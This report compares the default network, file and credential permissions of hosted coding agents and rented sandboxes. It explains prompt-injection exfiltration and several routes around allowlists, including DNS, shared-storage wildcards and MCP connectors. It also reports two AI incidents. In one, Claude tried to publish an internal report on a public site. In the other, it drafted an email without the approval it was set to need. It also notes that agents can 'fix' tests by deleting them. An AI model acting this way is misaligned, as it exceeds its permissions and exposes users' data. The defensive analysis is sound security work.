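# Default permissions on commercial platforms that run AI coding agents

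## What is a default grant, and why does it matter?

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits code, runs commands and works through a task over many steps. Some companies sell coding agents as a service, and others rent out isolated machines for agents to run in. Both kinds of vendor have to set defaults for which files the agent can open, which internet sites it can reach, which passwords and keys it holds and which commands it runs without asking. A default grant is any access the agent has before the customer changes any settings.

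The usual standard for judging such access is least privilege, which means a program should have only the access its task needs. Suppose a test fails and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent has to read the repository (the project's code and its history), change a file or two, run the tests, perhaps download a package the tests depend on, and push a branch (upload its changes as a separate line of work for a person to review). This involves four kinds of access: files, network, credentials and the shell, the command line from which a program can start other programs.

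| Step | Kind of grant | What the step needs | What a broad grant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Files | Read access to one repository | The whole home folder, private keys included |
| Edit the code | Files | Write access inside that repository | Write access to the computer's settings files |
| Run the tests | Shell | One test command | Any command the user could run |
| Download a package | Network, shell | One package registry | Any site, for sending as well as fetching |
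| Push a branch | Network, credentials | Write access to one branch | A token for every repository the user can reach |

The shell grant is the hardest to keep narrow. Running a test runs whatever code is in the test file, and installing a package can run a script that a stranger wrote. Permission to run one test command is therefore close to permission to run any command, so the limits on files, network and credentials must restrict every program the agent starts.

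### Three kinds of product

A hosted agent, such as Codex cloud, Copilot cloud agent or Devin, runs on its vendor's machines. The customer connects a repository, describes a task and gets back a proposed change. Because the vendor supplies the machine and the network rules, it decides most of the default grants.

A local agent runs on the user's computer, which also holds the user's mail, browser profile and saved logins. The default grant determines how much of this the agent can access.

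A rented sandbox is an isolated machine that a customer rents by the minute or hour to run an agent of its choice. Examples include E2B, Modal and Vercel Sandbox. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing* also lists Fly.io's Sprites, which keeps its state between tasks and runs on microVMs (small virtual machines, each with its own operating-system kernel). The seller does not know what the customer will run. The sandbox's defaults mostly concern network traffic in and out, and the customer supplies the files and credentials.

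The same brand name can refer to both a hosted agent and a local one. Codex comes in both forms, which have different defaults. Anthropic also sells Claude Code in both forms.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts

A sandbox is a technical limit on what a program can touch, whatever the program tries. An approval prompt is the agent's request for a person's permission before it takes an action. UT Austin's undated course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, summarize the two as what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

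OpenAI answers them with two separate settings in the local version of Codex. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation as of June 2026, the default mode for local work lets the agent read files, edit within its workspace and run routine commands there, and the agent asks when it needs to go further. Claude Code relies more on permission prompts. Its permission rules and prompts apply from the start, while the sandbox around its shell commands is off until the user turns it on, according to UT Austin.

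Approval prompts and sandboxes fail differently. A prompt protects only a user who reads and understands the command. A sandbox works with nobody watching, but it does not distinguish good edits from bad ones, so an agent can "fix" a failing test by deleting it without leaving the sandbox. Vendors have lately added automated reviewers, which approve or block actions in the user's place. These are a form of approval, because they judge each action and can get it wrong.

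### Prompt injection, exfiltration and a dangerous combination

A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, including bug reports, package documentation and web pages. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in this text, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this happens because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which people directly trick a model into producing something embarrassing. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem, even though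 it puts their own data and their users' data at risk.

Injected instructions often aim at exfiltration, which means sending private data somewhere it should not go. When OpenAI gave Codex cloud internet access in June 2025, it published an example, reproduced in Willison's *Codex agent internet access* (2025), in which an ordinary-looking bug report contains a request to run a short script that sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. Exfiltration does not require an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

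Willison warns that an agent gives an attacker everything needed to steal private data if it can access that data, read untrusted content and communicate outward. The test-fixing agent meets all three conditions if the repository is private, the package comes from a stranger and the network is open. Each permission has a plain reason, so reviewing the settings one at a time can miss the danger of combining them.

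The remedy is to remove one of the three. In later posts tagged “lethal-trifecta” (2026), Willison says the outward channel is generally the easiest to remove. But an agent barred from every website may still be able to send data out by pushing it to a public repository. Network limits also depend on file limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with unrestricted file access could break out of its sandbox and regain the network, while one with unrestricted network access could send away the user's private keys.

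The warning still holds as a rule for setting defaults, although injection attacks are now less likely to succeed against newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, Claude Code's automated review. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable Codex mode, 5.83% succeeded. Willison welcomed the result in August 2026 but wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any reviewer could catch a malicious package whose setup instructions look normal. His caution is partly justified, because the testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model. The result is therefore little evidence of how the current models would handle attacks tuned against them.

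### Four principles from 1975

The standards for judging default grants date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared computers. They meant the principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one may still be sound, but someone should check it. Four of the principles apply directly to coding agents.

The first is least privilege. For example, GitHub's coding agent can push to a dedicated branch but not directly to the project's main one (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*). Many agents have much broader access than they need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task requires them. Restricting that access is hard, the paper explains, because a language model can do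 many different jobs and its needs change with each request, whereas an ordinary program does a known job, so an engineer can list what it needs. A vendor sets its defaults before any request is made, so a default grant can at best fit the typical task.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Codex cloud followed this principle in June 2025, when it introduced internet access but left it off by default. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people notice access wrongly refused more readily than access wrongly allowed. If an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, with everything else refused) omits a site the agent needs, the download fails and the developer finds out within minutes. A list of forbidden sites that omits a dangerous one causes no such failure, so the developer may not notice the mistake.

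Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. A Claude Code rule that stops the file-reading tool from opening private keys does not meet this standard if a shell command can still print them. UT Austin warns students about this gap. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that the sandbox around shell commands does not cover everything that runs in a session.

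Psychological acceptability means that people can use a protection routinely and correctly. Frequent approval prompts do badly by this standard. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests approval fatigue.

### Why the default matters when a setting exists

A vendor can answer any complaint about a loose default by pointing to the setting that tightens it, but that answer is weak if few customers change the setting.

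In other fields, many users leave default settings unchanged. Stahie (2025), in *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?*, reports a survey of 3,242 broadband users in which 47% had never changed their router's default settings and 81% had kept its default administrator password. Most participants in *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), a study of online accounts, had also kept permissive defaults, and one feared that changing them would break the email. The research as a whole is weaker than its reputation. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 148 papers on secure defaults and found claims that some or most people never change them, a contrary finding that owners of wireless networks often do, and much speculation in place of data. One result in the review isolates the effect of the default well. Participants gladly used two-factor login when it was set up for them at registration, but would not go through the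 steps to add it later.

Developers who use coding agents, by contrast, often change the defaults, and the recorded changes loosen them. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming-language interpreter, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing prompts with auto mode, and they cover one local agent, so they may not apply to hosted agents or rented sandboxes, where prompts play a smaller part. Still, they suggest that a strict default can push users into looser settings than a moderate default would have given them.

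Defaults also affect which permissions users are asked about. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. But users won't be prompted to make that choice if the default already includes the folder containing the data. A vendor can also change the settings of many users at once by changing a default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode, except for customers who had chosen otherwise.

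Some customers believe they have tightened a permission setting when they have only given the agent a written instruction. Claude Code reads a project file named CLAUDE.md, in which developers leave instructions such as "never commit secrets". Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 of these files and compared their security rules with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strict a match Yan required. The rest depend on the model following the text unless the developer adds another kind of check, and the file doesn't show which rules have a matching control. The percentages cover only the rules that the search method found, which were about two thirds of those eligible.

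### What documentation can and cannot prove

Most of what outsiders know about default grants comes from vendors' documentation. This documentation is good evidence of what a vendor intends and tells its customers on a given date. It is stronger evidence when the vendor admits a gap, as Anthropic does about its sandbox, because a company has little reason to invent one.

An agent's actual behaviour can differ from its permission setting. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The chatbot is not a coding agent, but a coding agent's permission labels may also fail to match what it does. All five products were closed-source,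 so the researchers could observe results but not inspect the rules that produced them.

Careful readers also get documentation wrong. Yan built a reference table of Claude Code's controls from the official pages, then audited it and found three errors. Yan had described one setting as restricting the agent to certain folders, when it actually gives the agent access to additional ones. Yan had also written that a list of allowed domains blocks all others, which it does only in combination with a stricter option. The third error was leaving out a control that protects credentials. None of the errors changed Yan's results, but a customer who made the second one would run an agent with open network access while believing it was limited to the listed domains.

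A documented default can also depend on the machine. On Linux, the Codex sandbox relies on a separate program called bubblewrap or on a bundled substitute, and the substitute needs a kernel feature that some distributions restrict. OpenAI documents a startup warning for that case. Only a test on a particular machine can show whether the sandbox works there.

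## Which internet sites can a hosted coding agent reach by default?

In 2026, vendors' default network rules for hosted agents ranged from no internet access to access to any public site. The table orders eight agents from most to least restricted by the outbound traffic (egress) they allow once the model is in control.

| Hosted agent | What its commands can reach by default | As of |
|---|---|---|
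| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | No site, once setup has finished | May 2026 |
| Snowflake Cloud Agents | Snowflake and a fixed list of package managers, for downloads only | November 2026 |
| Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) | GitHub and a recommended list of package sources | August 2026 |
| Claude Code on the web (Anthropic) | A broader list that also covers code hosts and whole cloud platforms | November 2026 |
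| Cursor cloud agents | The open internet | September 2026 |
| Jules (Google) | The open internet | July 2026 |
| Vibe (Mistral) | The open internet, with rate limits | December 2026 |
| Devin, without a security profile | The open internet | August 2026 |

The order of the last four means little. The important differences are between an agent that is offline, one that can reach only listed sites, and one with neither restriction.

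### Codex's two phases

OpenAI divides each Codex cloud task into a setup phase, when a script installs the project's dependencies, and an agent phase, when the model is in control. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration*, sets out the order of events:

1. Codex creates a container (an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel) and copies the repository into it.
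2. Codex runs the customer's setup script. If it has a saved container from an earlier task, it runs a maintenance script instead.
3. Codex saves the state of the container for later tasks.
4. Codex applies the customer's internet policy, which by default cuts off access.
5. The model starts work, editing files, running commands and checking the results.

As of May 2026, the setup scripts in step 2 have full internet access, but the agent that runs after them has none by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. OpenAI removes the customer's stored secrets before the agent starts, according to *Agent approvals & security*.

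OpenAI gives four reasons for keeping the agent offline: prompt injection, leaks of code or secrets, malicious or vulnerable software, and content with licence restrictions. The first two explain why internet access is more dangerous in the agent phase than during setup. A customer writes the setup script before the task begins, and text on a web page can't rewrite it to contact a different server. But in the agent phase, the model chooses each command after reading text that may come from strangers.

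Allowing network access during setup and keeping the agent offline afterward protects well against a manipulated model but only partly against a malicious package. Any code that a package runs during installation has open network access. If the harmful code runs only later, when the agent starts the tests, the offline phase stops it from sending anything out.

The default also confuses some customers. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users describe agents that could not install JavaScript packages and so could not run the tests properly. One asked whether fixing failing tests in the cloud was even possible. Another worked out that the install command belonged in the setup script. That helped, but someone who followed the advice still got errors from one package and had no interactive terminal to investigate them. Saltzer and Schroeder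 preferred this kind of failure because users notice it straight away.

Copilot has a similar stage for a different reason. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* says Copilot can work out a project's dependencies by trial and error, but this is slow and unreliable and may fail completely for private packages. Customers can therefore write setup steps that run before the agent starts, and GitHub's firewall does not cover these steps. Public package sources stay reachable afterwards, so Copilot can usually install something the customer forgot.

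In Claude Code on the web, the setup script has the same network access as the session that follows it. If a customer chooses the "None" access level, package installs in the script fail, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environments* (November 2026). To reproduce Codex's arrangement, a customer would have to start a session with some access and then switch it off by hand. The change takes effect in a running session within about a minute.

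### Package managers and nothing else

Snowflake, a data-storage company, sells a coding assistant called CoCo that runs shell commands in a cloud container. By default, the container can reach public package managers for languages such as Python, JavaScript and Rust, and sources of Linux packages. Snowflake's *Cloud Agents* (November 2026) states that these connections are read-only, so CoCo can install packages but cannot publish them. The container cannot reach anything else outside Snowflake, including arbitrary websites and a company's private package registry.

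This default is close to what the test-fixing agent in the previous section needs, because it allows the download and little else. Snowflake did not yet support connections to additional sites, so a team whose tests depend on a private package could not download it from inside the container.

Web search is a separate permission from network access for the agent's commands. Snowflake leaves it off until an account administrator enables it. The agent can then receive text from the web, but its commands still cannot open most websites. OpenAI's local Codex searches a stored index of web results by default instead of live pages. OpenAI says the index reduces exposure to injected instructions but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

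### Open by default

Cursor gives its cloud agents internet access by default and lets them run every terminal command without approval. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* (September 2026) warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to trick the agent into uploading code to a malicious website. Customers can limit access to Cursor's default domains plus their own additions, or almost entirely to domains they list themselves.

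Cursor's *Security overview* lists egress controls first among the layers that contain this risk. It also argues that an unattended agent with egress restrictions and minimal permissions can be safer than a developer's laptop, which usually has full internet access. That comparison is fair for customers who have turned on the restrictions, which are off by default.

The argument for open internet access is that agents need to do what developers do. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* argues that agents are only as capable as their environments, and that an agent needs to run tests, query services and reach APIs (interfaces that let programs use other services) to check its work. A list of allowed package sites does not help an agent test a payment feature against the payment company's servers or read the documentation for an unfamiliar library.

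As of December 2026, Mistral's *Sandbox environment* says the Vibe agent needs outbound access to install dependencies, fetch documentation and use other companies' APIs. Mistral manages the connection and limits the rate of requests. It also blocks inbound connections from the public internet, but this does not stop the agent from sending data out. Customers cannot yet set their own allowlist, so cautious customers have to limit what enters the sandbox. Mistral advises using only test or least-privilege credentials.

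Google runs Jules in a virtual machine with internet access. Google's *FAQ* (July 2026) says that customers are responsible for the code they run and should take the same precautions as on any public or shared computer. By contrast, in Google's service for companies that build their own agents, the sandbox has no external network access until the customer sets an allowlist, according to Google Cloud's undated *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. The most likely explanation is that a company building an agent expects to configure it, while a developer trying Jules expects it to work on the first task.

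Cognition, which makes Devin, lets its customers' administrators decide which sites the agent can reach. They can write a security profile, a reusable set of restrictions that may include a network allowlist. *Security Profiles* (August 2026) describes every restriction as optional, so a profile that limits only repository access doesn't restrict network access. Sessions set to "no profile" run unrestricted unless an administrator has made a profile mandatory at a higher level.

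### How an allowlist works

A vendor can enforce an allowlist by blocking all direct connections from the agent's machine and routing its traffic through a proxy, a server that makes connections for other programs. If the agent runs a command to download a Python package, the command sends the proxy a request to connect to pypi.org, and the proxy connects only if that domain is on the list. Anthropic's sandbox for local Claude Code works this way, with the proxy running outside the sandbox. *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that all outbound traffic in Codex cloud also passes through a proxy.

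Checking only a request's domain cannot distinguish downloads from uploads. Web requests carry a method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to send it, but encryption hides the method from anything between the sender and the server. Vaughan notes that Codex's proxy ends the encrypted connection itself, which lets it read the request. OpenAI can therefore let customers who turn on internet access restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that ask for information. Snowflake applies a similar limit by default. Such limits greatly reduce what an agent can send out but don't block it completely, since even a request for a file sends some information to the server.

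GitHub uses a firewall on the machine where Copilot works. The firewall's rules can name a whole domain or only one path on a site, so a customer can allow one project's folder on a package server and block the rest. In July 2025, GitHub began letting customers use a settings page to add hosts, drop the recommended list or switch off the firewall, according to its *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). If the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed change with the address and the command that tried to reach it.

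Under a network policy, Devin can see its allowlist and ask the user to approve a destination that isn't on it. Approval opens that destination for the rest of the session, unless a mandatory profile forbids it. This saves the user from having to change the settings, but it also brings back approval prompts and the fatigue they cause.

The same entry in a list of allowed sites can mean different things in different products. In a customer's list for Copilot, a plain domain also covers its subdomains. In the local version of Codex, a plain domain covers only itself, and the customer must add an asterisk to include subdomains. In Devin, an asterisk matches any run of characters, including dots. A customer who copies a list from one product to another may therefore allow more or fewer sites than they intended.

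Domain names are also an imperfect way to identify a server, because a domain's owner controls which numerical address a program connects to when it uses the name. Local Codex's optional proxy refuses any name that translates to a private network address, even if the name is on the allowlist. OpenAI acknowledges that the owner could still change the address after the proxy checks it, and recommends more controls for customers who face that threat.

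### What the allowlist does not cover

Some traffic bypasses these checks. GitHub states, as of August 2026, that Copilot's firewall applies only to programs the agent starts through its shell tool, not to setup steps or MCP servers (programs that offer an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol). GitHub adds that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that customers should not treat it as a complete security solution.

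The firewall does not work on Windows or on self-hosted runners (machines that customers host themselves to carry out jobs). Customers with self-hosted runners must disable the firewall before Copilot will work, and GitHub tells them to set up their own network controls. If they don't, Copilot has whatever network access the machine has.

Several kinds of traffic bypass the allowlist in Claude Code on the web. GitHub operations go through a dedicated proxy. Requests from MCP connectors, which link Claude to outside services, go through Anthropic's own servers. If a customer stores a key for a service, sessions can reach that service even if the network level would block it.

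Claude Code keeps its connection to Anthropic's API at every access level, because the model runs there. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* (September 2026) warns that this connection may allow data to leave the virtual machine even when the customer has disabled network access. The "None" level therefore blocks only the session's ordinary network access.

Cursor and Devin have similar exceptions. Cursor's strictest mode still lets the agent reach Cursor's services and the sites that host customers' code. Devin automatically allows the proxy it uses for connected repositories, and it manages MCP servers separately from the network policy. By default, a Devin session can use any MCP server the customer's organization has installed.

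Exceptions to the default network restrictions don't necessarily weaken security. Hosted agents have to reach their model and fetch the customer's code, and a dedicated channel can apply finer rules than a list of domains. For example, Anthropic's GitHub proxy blocks API requests about repositories that the customer has not attached to the session, which a plain allowlist entry for GitHub's API would permit.

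MCP connectors are harder to judge because what they can send, and to whom, varies by connector. Anthropic recommends turning off any that a session does not need. Trimming the list of domains does not affect connectors, so a customer who has trimmed it should review the connectors too.

### How wide is a default allowlist?

Network access can be called "limited" whether the allowlist is short or long, and Anthropic's is long. Its default level was called "Trusted" until at least September 2026. By 22 November, Anthropic had renamed it "Limited", with a box labelled "Allow package managers" already checked. Environments saved under the old name kept the same access.

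The label describes only part of the list, which as of November also included code-hosting sites, monitoring services and large parts of several cloud platforms. Some entries are wildcards, which allow every subdomain of a domain. They include `*.amazonaws.com` for Amazon's cloud, `*.googleapis.com` for Google's services and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com` for Cloudflare's file storage. The Cloudflare entry did not appear in the July list in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

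Cursor warns its customers against a much narrower wildcard, one that covers storage in a single Amazon data-centre region. Its agents upload screenshots and videos to one storage area, or bucket, in that region, and customers who use an allowlist have to add that bucket's address for uploads to work. Cursor says a wildcard for the region would open access to every bucket there and create "an exfiltration path for a prompt-injected agent". Anyone can rent a bucket, so the shared domain name does not show who owns the data.

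Anthropic's default entry for Amazon is broader than the one in Cursor's warning. Claude Code's default is still stricter than Cursor's, because Cursor's agents can reach the whole internet until a customer chooses an allowlist. But Cursor's argument applies to any allowlist that includes shared storage, and Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion. *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that Anthropic's engineers used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating an allowlist as a "capability grant", because each permitted domain gives the agent every function available there. On that view, allowing a cloud platform's domain lets the agent do far more than download packages from it.

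Broad lists have practical advantages. Package managers often keep their files on rented cloud storage, so allowing only the package manager's own domain can break an install. Anthropic's July documentation described the default as covering "cloud SDKs", the toolkits that programs use to communicate with cloud platforms. A developer working on such a program may want the agent to test it. OpenAI observes that finding the right domains can take trial and error. Its "Common dependencies" list, which Codex customers have to select, includes broad domains such as google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com.

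GitHub's recommended allowlist suggests that package downloads do not require wildcards for whole cloud platforms. The *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of GitHub's allowlist reference, lists hosts individually. For Go and Dart packages, it permits particular folders on Google's storage service instead of the whole service. For files produced by GitHub's own automation system, it names twenty separate storage accounts on Microsoft's cloud. It includes some wildcards, such as those for Docker's domains, but none for all of Amazon's or Google's cloud.

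To keep its list this precise, GitHub has to update it whenever a package manager moves its files, and it needs a filter that can check paths as well as domains. The narrower list may also block a Copilot user's program from calling a cloud service during a test. The user then has to add the service by hand, whereas Claude Code may already allow it. For a developer who only wants an agent to install packages and run tests, GitHub's list is much closer to least privilege than Claude Code's.

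## What traffic do rented sandboxes let in and out by default?

Most companies that rent out sandboxes let them contact any site on the public internet by default. The main exceptions are services built to run short pieces of code, Daytona's lower billing tiers, and Docker's sandboxes. Docker's run on people's own computers instead of rented machines, but developers use them for the same purpose.

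| Sandbox | What it can reach on the public internet by default | As of |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | Any site | November 2026 |
| Modal | Any site | November 2026 |
| Vercel Sandbox | Any site | September 2026 |
| Deno Sandbox | Any site | January 2026 |
| Cloudflare Sandbox | Any site, by implication | Undated |
| Docker, cloud | Any site | November 2026 |
| Daytona, tiers 3 and 4 | Any site | December 2026 |
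| Daytona, tiers 1 and 2 | A long list of "essential services" | December 2026 |
| Docker, local | Nothing without a rule, but a preselected list allows common development sites | November 2026 |
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter, ready-made version | Limited access | Undated |
| Azure dynamic sessions | Nothing | May 2026 |

E2B gives every sandbox outbound access unless the customer switches it off when creating the sandbox. Modal allows connections to any public address, according to Modal's *Networking and security*. The default policy in Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* is called `allow-all`. Cloudflare's sandboxes presumably also start with internet access, since Cloudflare documents a setting that turns it off.

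The vendors' descriptions can sound stricter than their defaults. Deno's sandboxes have unrestricted outbound access until the customer writes an allowlist, though Deno's *Security* describes them as "governed by strict outbound policies". Modal calls its sandboxes "secure-by-default", meaning that a new sandbox cannot accept incoming connections or use the customer's other resources on Modal. Those limits are useful, but they don't stop code in the sandbox from sending out a repository that the customer put there.

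### Why sellers leave the internet open

Vercel says it chose its default so that the sandbox can install packages, download dependencies and pull in outside data. Vercel also cannot write one allowlist that suits every customer, because one may run a coding agent while another collects prices from shopping sites.

Customers who rent a sandbox know what job it will run and usually write the program that starts it, so they can cut off the internet with one extra line of code. A developer who types a task into Cursor or Jules has less reason to think about the network. An open default is therefore easier to defend in a rented sandbox than in a hosted agent, but it still relies on customers to add that line without being reminded.

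Vercel itself has published an argument that isolation is not enough without control of outbound traffic. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) points out that a prompt-injected agent can read the repository and upload it over the open connection without breaking out of its microVM.

Tuttle recommends changing a sandbox's network access during the job rather than keeping every sandbox offline. A sandbox could reach a package registry during setup, lose that access before generated code runs, briefly reach the destination for its results, and finish with no connection.

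Vercel and Modal let customers replace the network rules while a sandbox is running. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* includes an example that gives a setup script access to one host and then removes that access. Changing the rules this way resembles Codex cloud's two phases, except that the customer has to program the changes. Cloudflare added allow and deny lists, and rules for individual sandboxes, in April 2026, according to its *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026).

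Vercel offers its full firewall to customers on the free plan because it believes safety should not require a payment method. But a month after Tuttle's essay, the firewall's default was still `allow-all`, so by the essay's standard, customers who don't change the setting get only half a sandbox.

### Products that start closed

Dynamic sessions in Microsoft's Azure cloud block outbound traffic by default. Microsoft's *Use session pools in Azure Container Apps* warns that untrusted code with internet access could launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to knock it offline. A seller therefore has its own reason to block outbound traffic, even when the customer has no private data in the sandbox.

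Amazon's cloud division, AWS, supplies a ready-made code interpreter with "the most restrictive options". Customers who create their own choose between a "Sandbox" mode with limited external access and the public internet, according to AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter*. The ready-made one presumably uses Sandbox mode. AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* requires any program that creates a custom interpreter to specify the network mode. Google Cloud's sandbox for companies that build their own agents is also closed by default.

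A code interpreter typically runs a short program that a model has written to answer a question, such as a calculation on an uploaded spreadsheet. Many such programs never need the internet, so blocking it by default causes few problems. With that default, the test-fixing agent from the first section would get stuck as soon as it needed to download a package.

Microsoft's documentation is less clear about the default for a newer product, Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, which runs agents in microVMs. *Azure Container Apps Sandbox Client Library for Python* advertises a "deny-by-default posture", but *Control egress* tells users to set the default action to Deny, which should be unnecessary if Deny is already the default. Customers would be wise to check the setting.

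### Restricted access at Daytona

Daytona ties network access to the customer's billing tier. Its *Isolation* page describes outbound access as restricted on tiers 1 and 2 and open from tier 3 upward. Restricted sandboxes can still reach what Daytona calls essential services, and *Network Limits (Firewall)* lists more than 200 domain entries for these services.

Many entries on the list are package registries and code hosts. Others are much harder to call essential to a coding task, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's file storage, the upload site of the file-sharing service Box, Telegram's API and WhatsApp. The list also includes wildcards for Heroku, Vercel and Cloudflare Workers, where anyone can publish a program under a shared domain.

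Daytona says its firewall prevents untrusted code from exfiltrating data, but it can't do so reliably with this list, because Cursor's warning about shared storage applies to many of the entries. The tiers make more sense as a guard against new customers who might misuse the network. That would also explain why access opens at higher tiers, though Daytona doesn't give this as the reason.

Customers on tiers 1 and 2, whose traffic is restricted by default, cannot narrow the list or block all traffic for a particular sandbox. Customers on tiers 3 and 4 can block all traffic or write their own allowlist, and either choice also blocks the essential services.

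### Gaps after a customer restricts access

Blocking all outbound traffic is simple, but allowing only some of it is harder, partly because programs have to use DNS to look up the numerical address behind a domain name. These lookups can carry data out, because the requested name can contain data and reach a server that the domain's owner controls.

When an E2B customer allows a domain, E2B also opens all traffic to 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS server. Adding that address to the deny list does not block it, so the customer has to use a separate DNS setting. In Vercel Sandbox, a policy that allows only IP address ranges leaves DNS unrestricted, and Vercel warns that code can use DNS lookups to send data. Vercel's `deny-all` mode blocks DNS as well.

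For ordinary allowed domains, Vercel and Modal check the site's name without decrypting the connection, so they cannot block uploads to a permitted site. E2B warns that allowing one hostname on shared storage can also allow traffic to other destinations behind the same servers.

A quick test from inside an E2B sandbox can also mislead the customer. A blocked connection may look successful because the firewall accepts it before checking whether to pass any traffic on. E2B advises checking for a reply from the destination.

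### Internal addresses

Even an open sandbox should not be able to reach every address. A sandbox in a data centre may share a network with machines that the public cannot reach, such as databases and administrative servers. These machines use addresses reserved for private networks, including those that begin with 10 or 192.168. Services on a private network sometimes accept any request from a neighbouring machine, so a sandbox that can reach them may not need a password.

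Loopback addresses, which begin with 127, let a machine contact itself. Link-local addresses, which begin with 169.254, work only on the immediate network, and cloud providers commonly put their metadata service at one. Programs get information from this service about the machine they run on, which can include temporary credentials for a cloud account. If code in a sandbox could reach the host's metadata service, it might obtain the sandbox vendor's own credentials, which could give access to far more than one customer's files.

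E2B blocks private, loopback and link-local addresses for every sandbox, as well as addresses from 100.64 to 100.127, which internet providers and some private-network products use internally. It enforces the block from outside the sandbox, and customers cannot disable it. By default, Modal allows connections only to public addresses, and Vercel allows connections to the public internet.

On a developer's own computer, private addresses lead to the home or office network. Docker's older local product allowed internet access by default but blocked private, loopback and link-local ranges. Docker's *Network policies* (March 2026) lists cloud metadata services among the things this blocked. The product's proxy looked up each site's IP address before deciding whether to allow a connection, so giving a private machine an ordinary-looking domain name did not get around the block.

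To save time, Docker skipped the address check for hosts on the allowlist. By default the list included only Anthropic's sites, but Docker also skipped the check for every host a customer added. Local Codex's proxy makes no such exception.

The documentation for Docker's newer local product changed on whether a policy can unblock private addresses. On 11 May 2026, Docker's *Default security posture* listed private and link-local ranges among the blocks that no policy could change. Two weeks later, Docker's *Policies* gave an example rule that opens a remote-login port at 10.1.2.3, a private address. By 25 November, Docker had removed private ranges from the list of unchangeable blocks. The product still blocks private ranges by default, but a broad allow rule may unblock them.

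### Connections from outside

A sandbox has to let some traffic in. If an agent builds a website, for instance, the developer will want to open it in a browser. The vendors differ on who can connect by default.

| Sandbox | Who can connect by default | As of |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, new projects | Anyone with the sandbox's access token | Since 30 October 2026 |
| E2B, older projects with no saved setting | Anyone with the URL | Late 2026 |
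| Modal | Nobody | November 2026 |
| Daytona | Anyone with a valid token or signed URL | December 2026 |
| Azure dynamic sessions | Callers with an authorization token | May 2026 |

The old default was risky because E2B's Code Interpreter listens on port 49999 and runs any code it receives. On a public sandbox, anyone who knows the URL for that port can run code and read the sandbox's files without using prompt injection. The URL works like a password, but people paste URLs into chats and programs write them to logs.

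Projects created since 30 October 2026 are private by default, and every request must include the sandbox's token. E2B's software development kit (SDK), the library that customers' programs use to control sandboxes, sends the token automatically, so customers who connect only through the SDK lose nothing by making a sandbox private. E2B recommends that they do.

Older projects keep their existing default after the change, which is public if nobody has saved a setting, and running or resumed sandboxes keep the setting they started with. Sandboxes in new projects can also become public by accident. Older versions of the Python SDK make a sandbox public if the customer sets another network option without specifying public access, so someone trying to restrict outbound traffic could open the sandbox to inbound traffic. E2B recommends version 2.60.0 or later, which reliably follows the project's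 default.

Modal's sandboxes accept no incoming connections by default, but customers can issue connection tokens or open particular ports. Customers can limit encrypted connections to certain addresses, but ports opened without encryption still accept connections from anywhere. Azure requires a token to access a pool of sessions, and a session identifier selects one of them. Microsoft leaves it to the customer's application to keep users out of one another's sessions.

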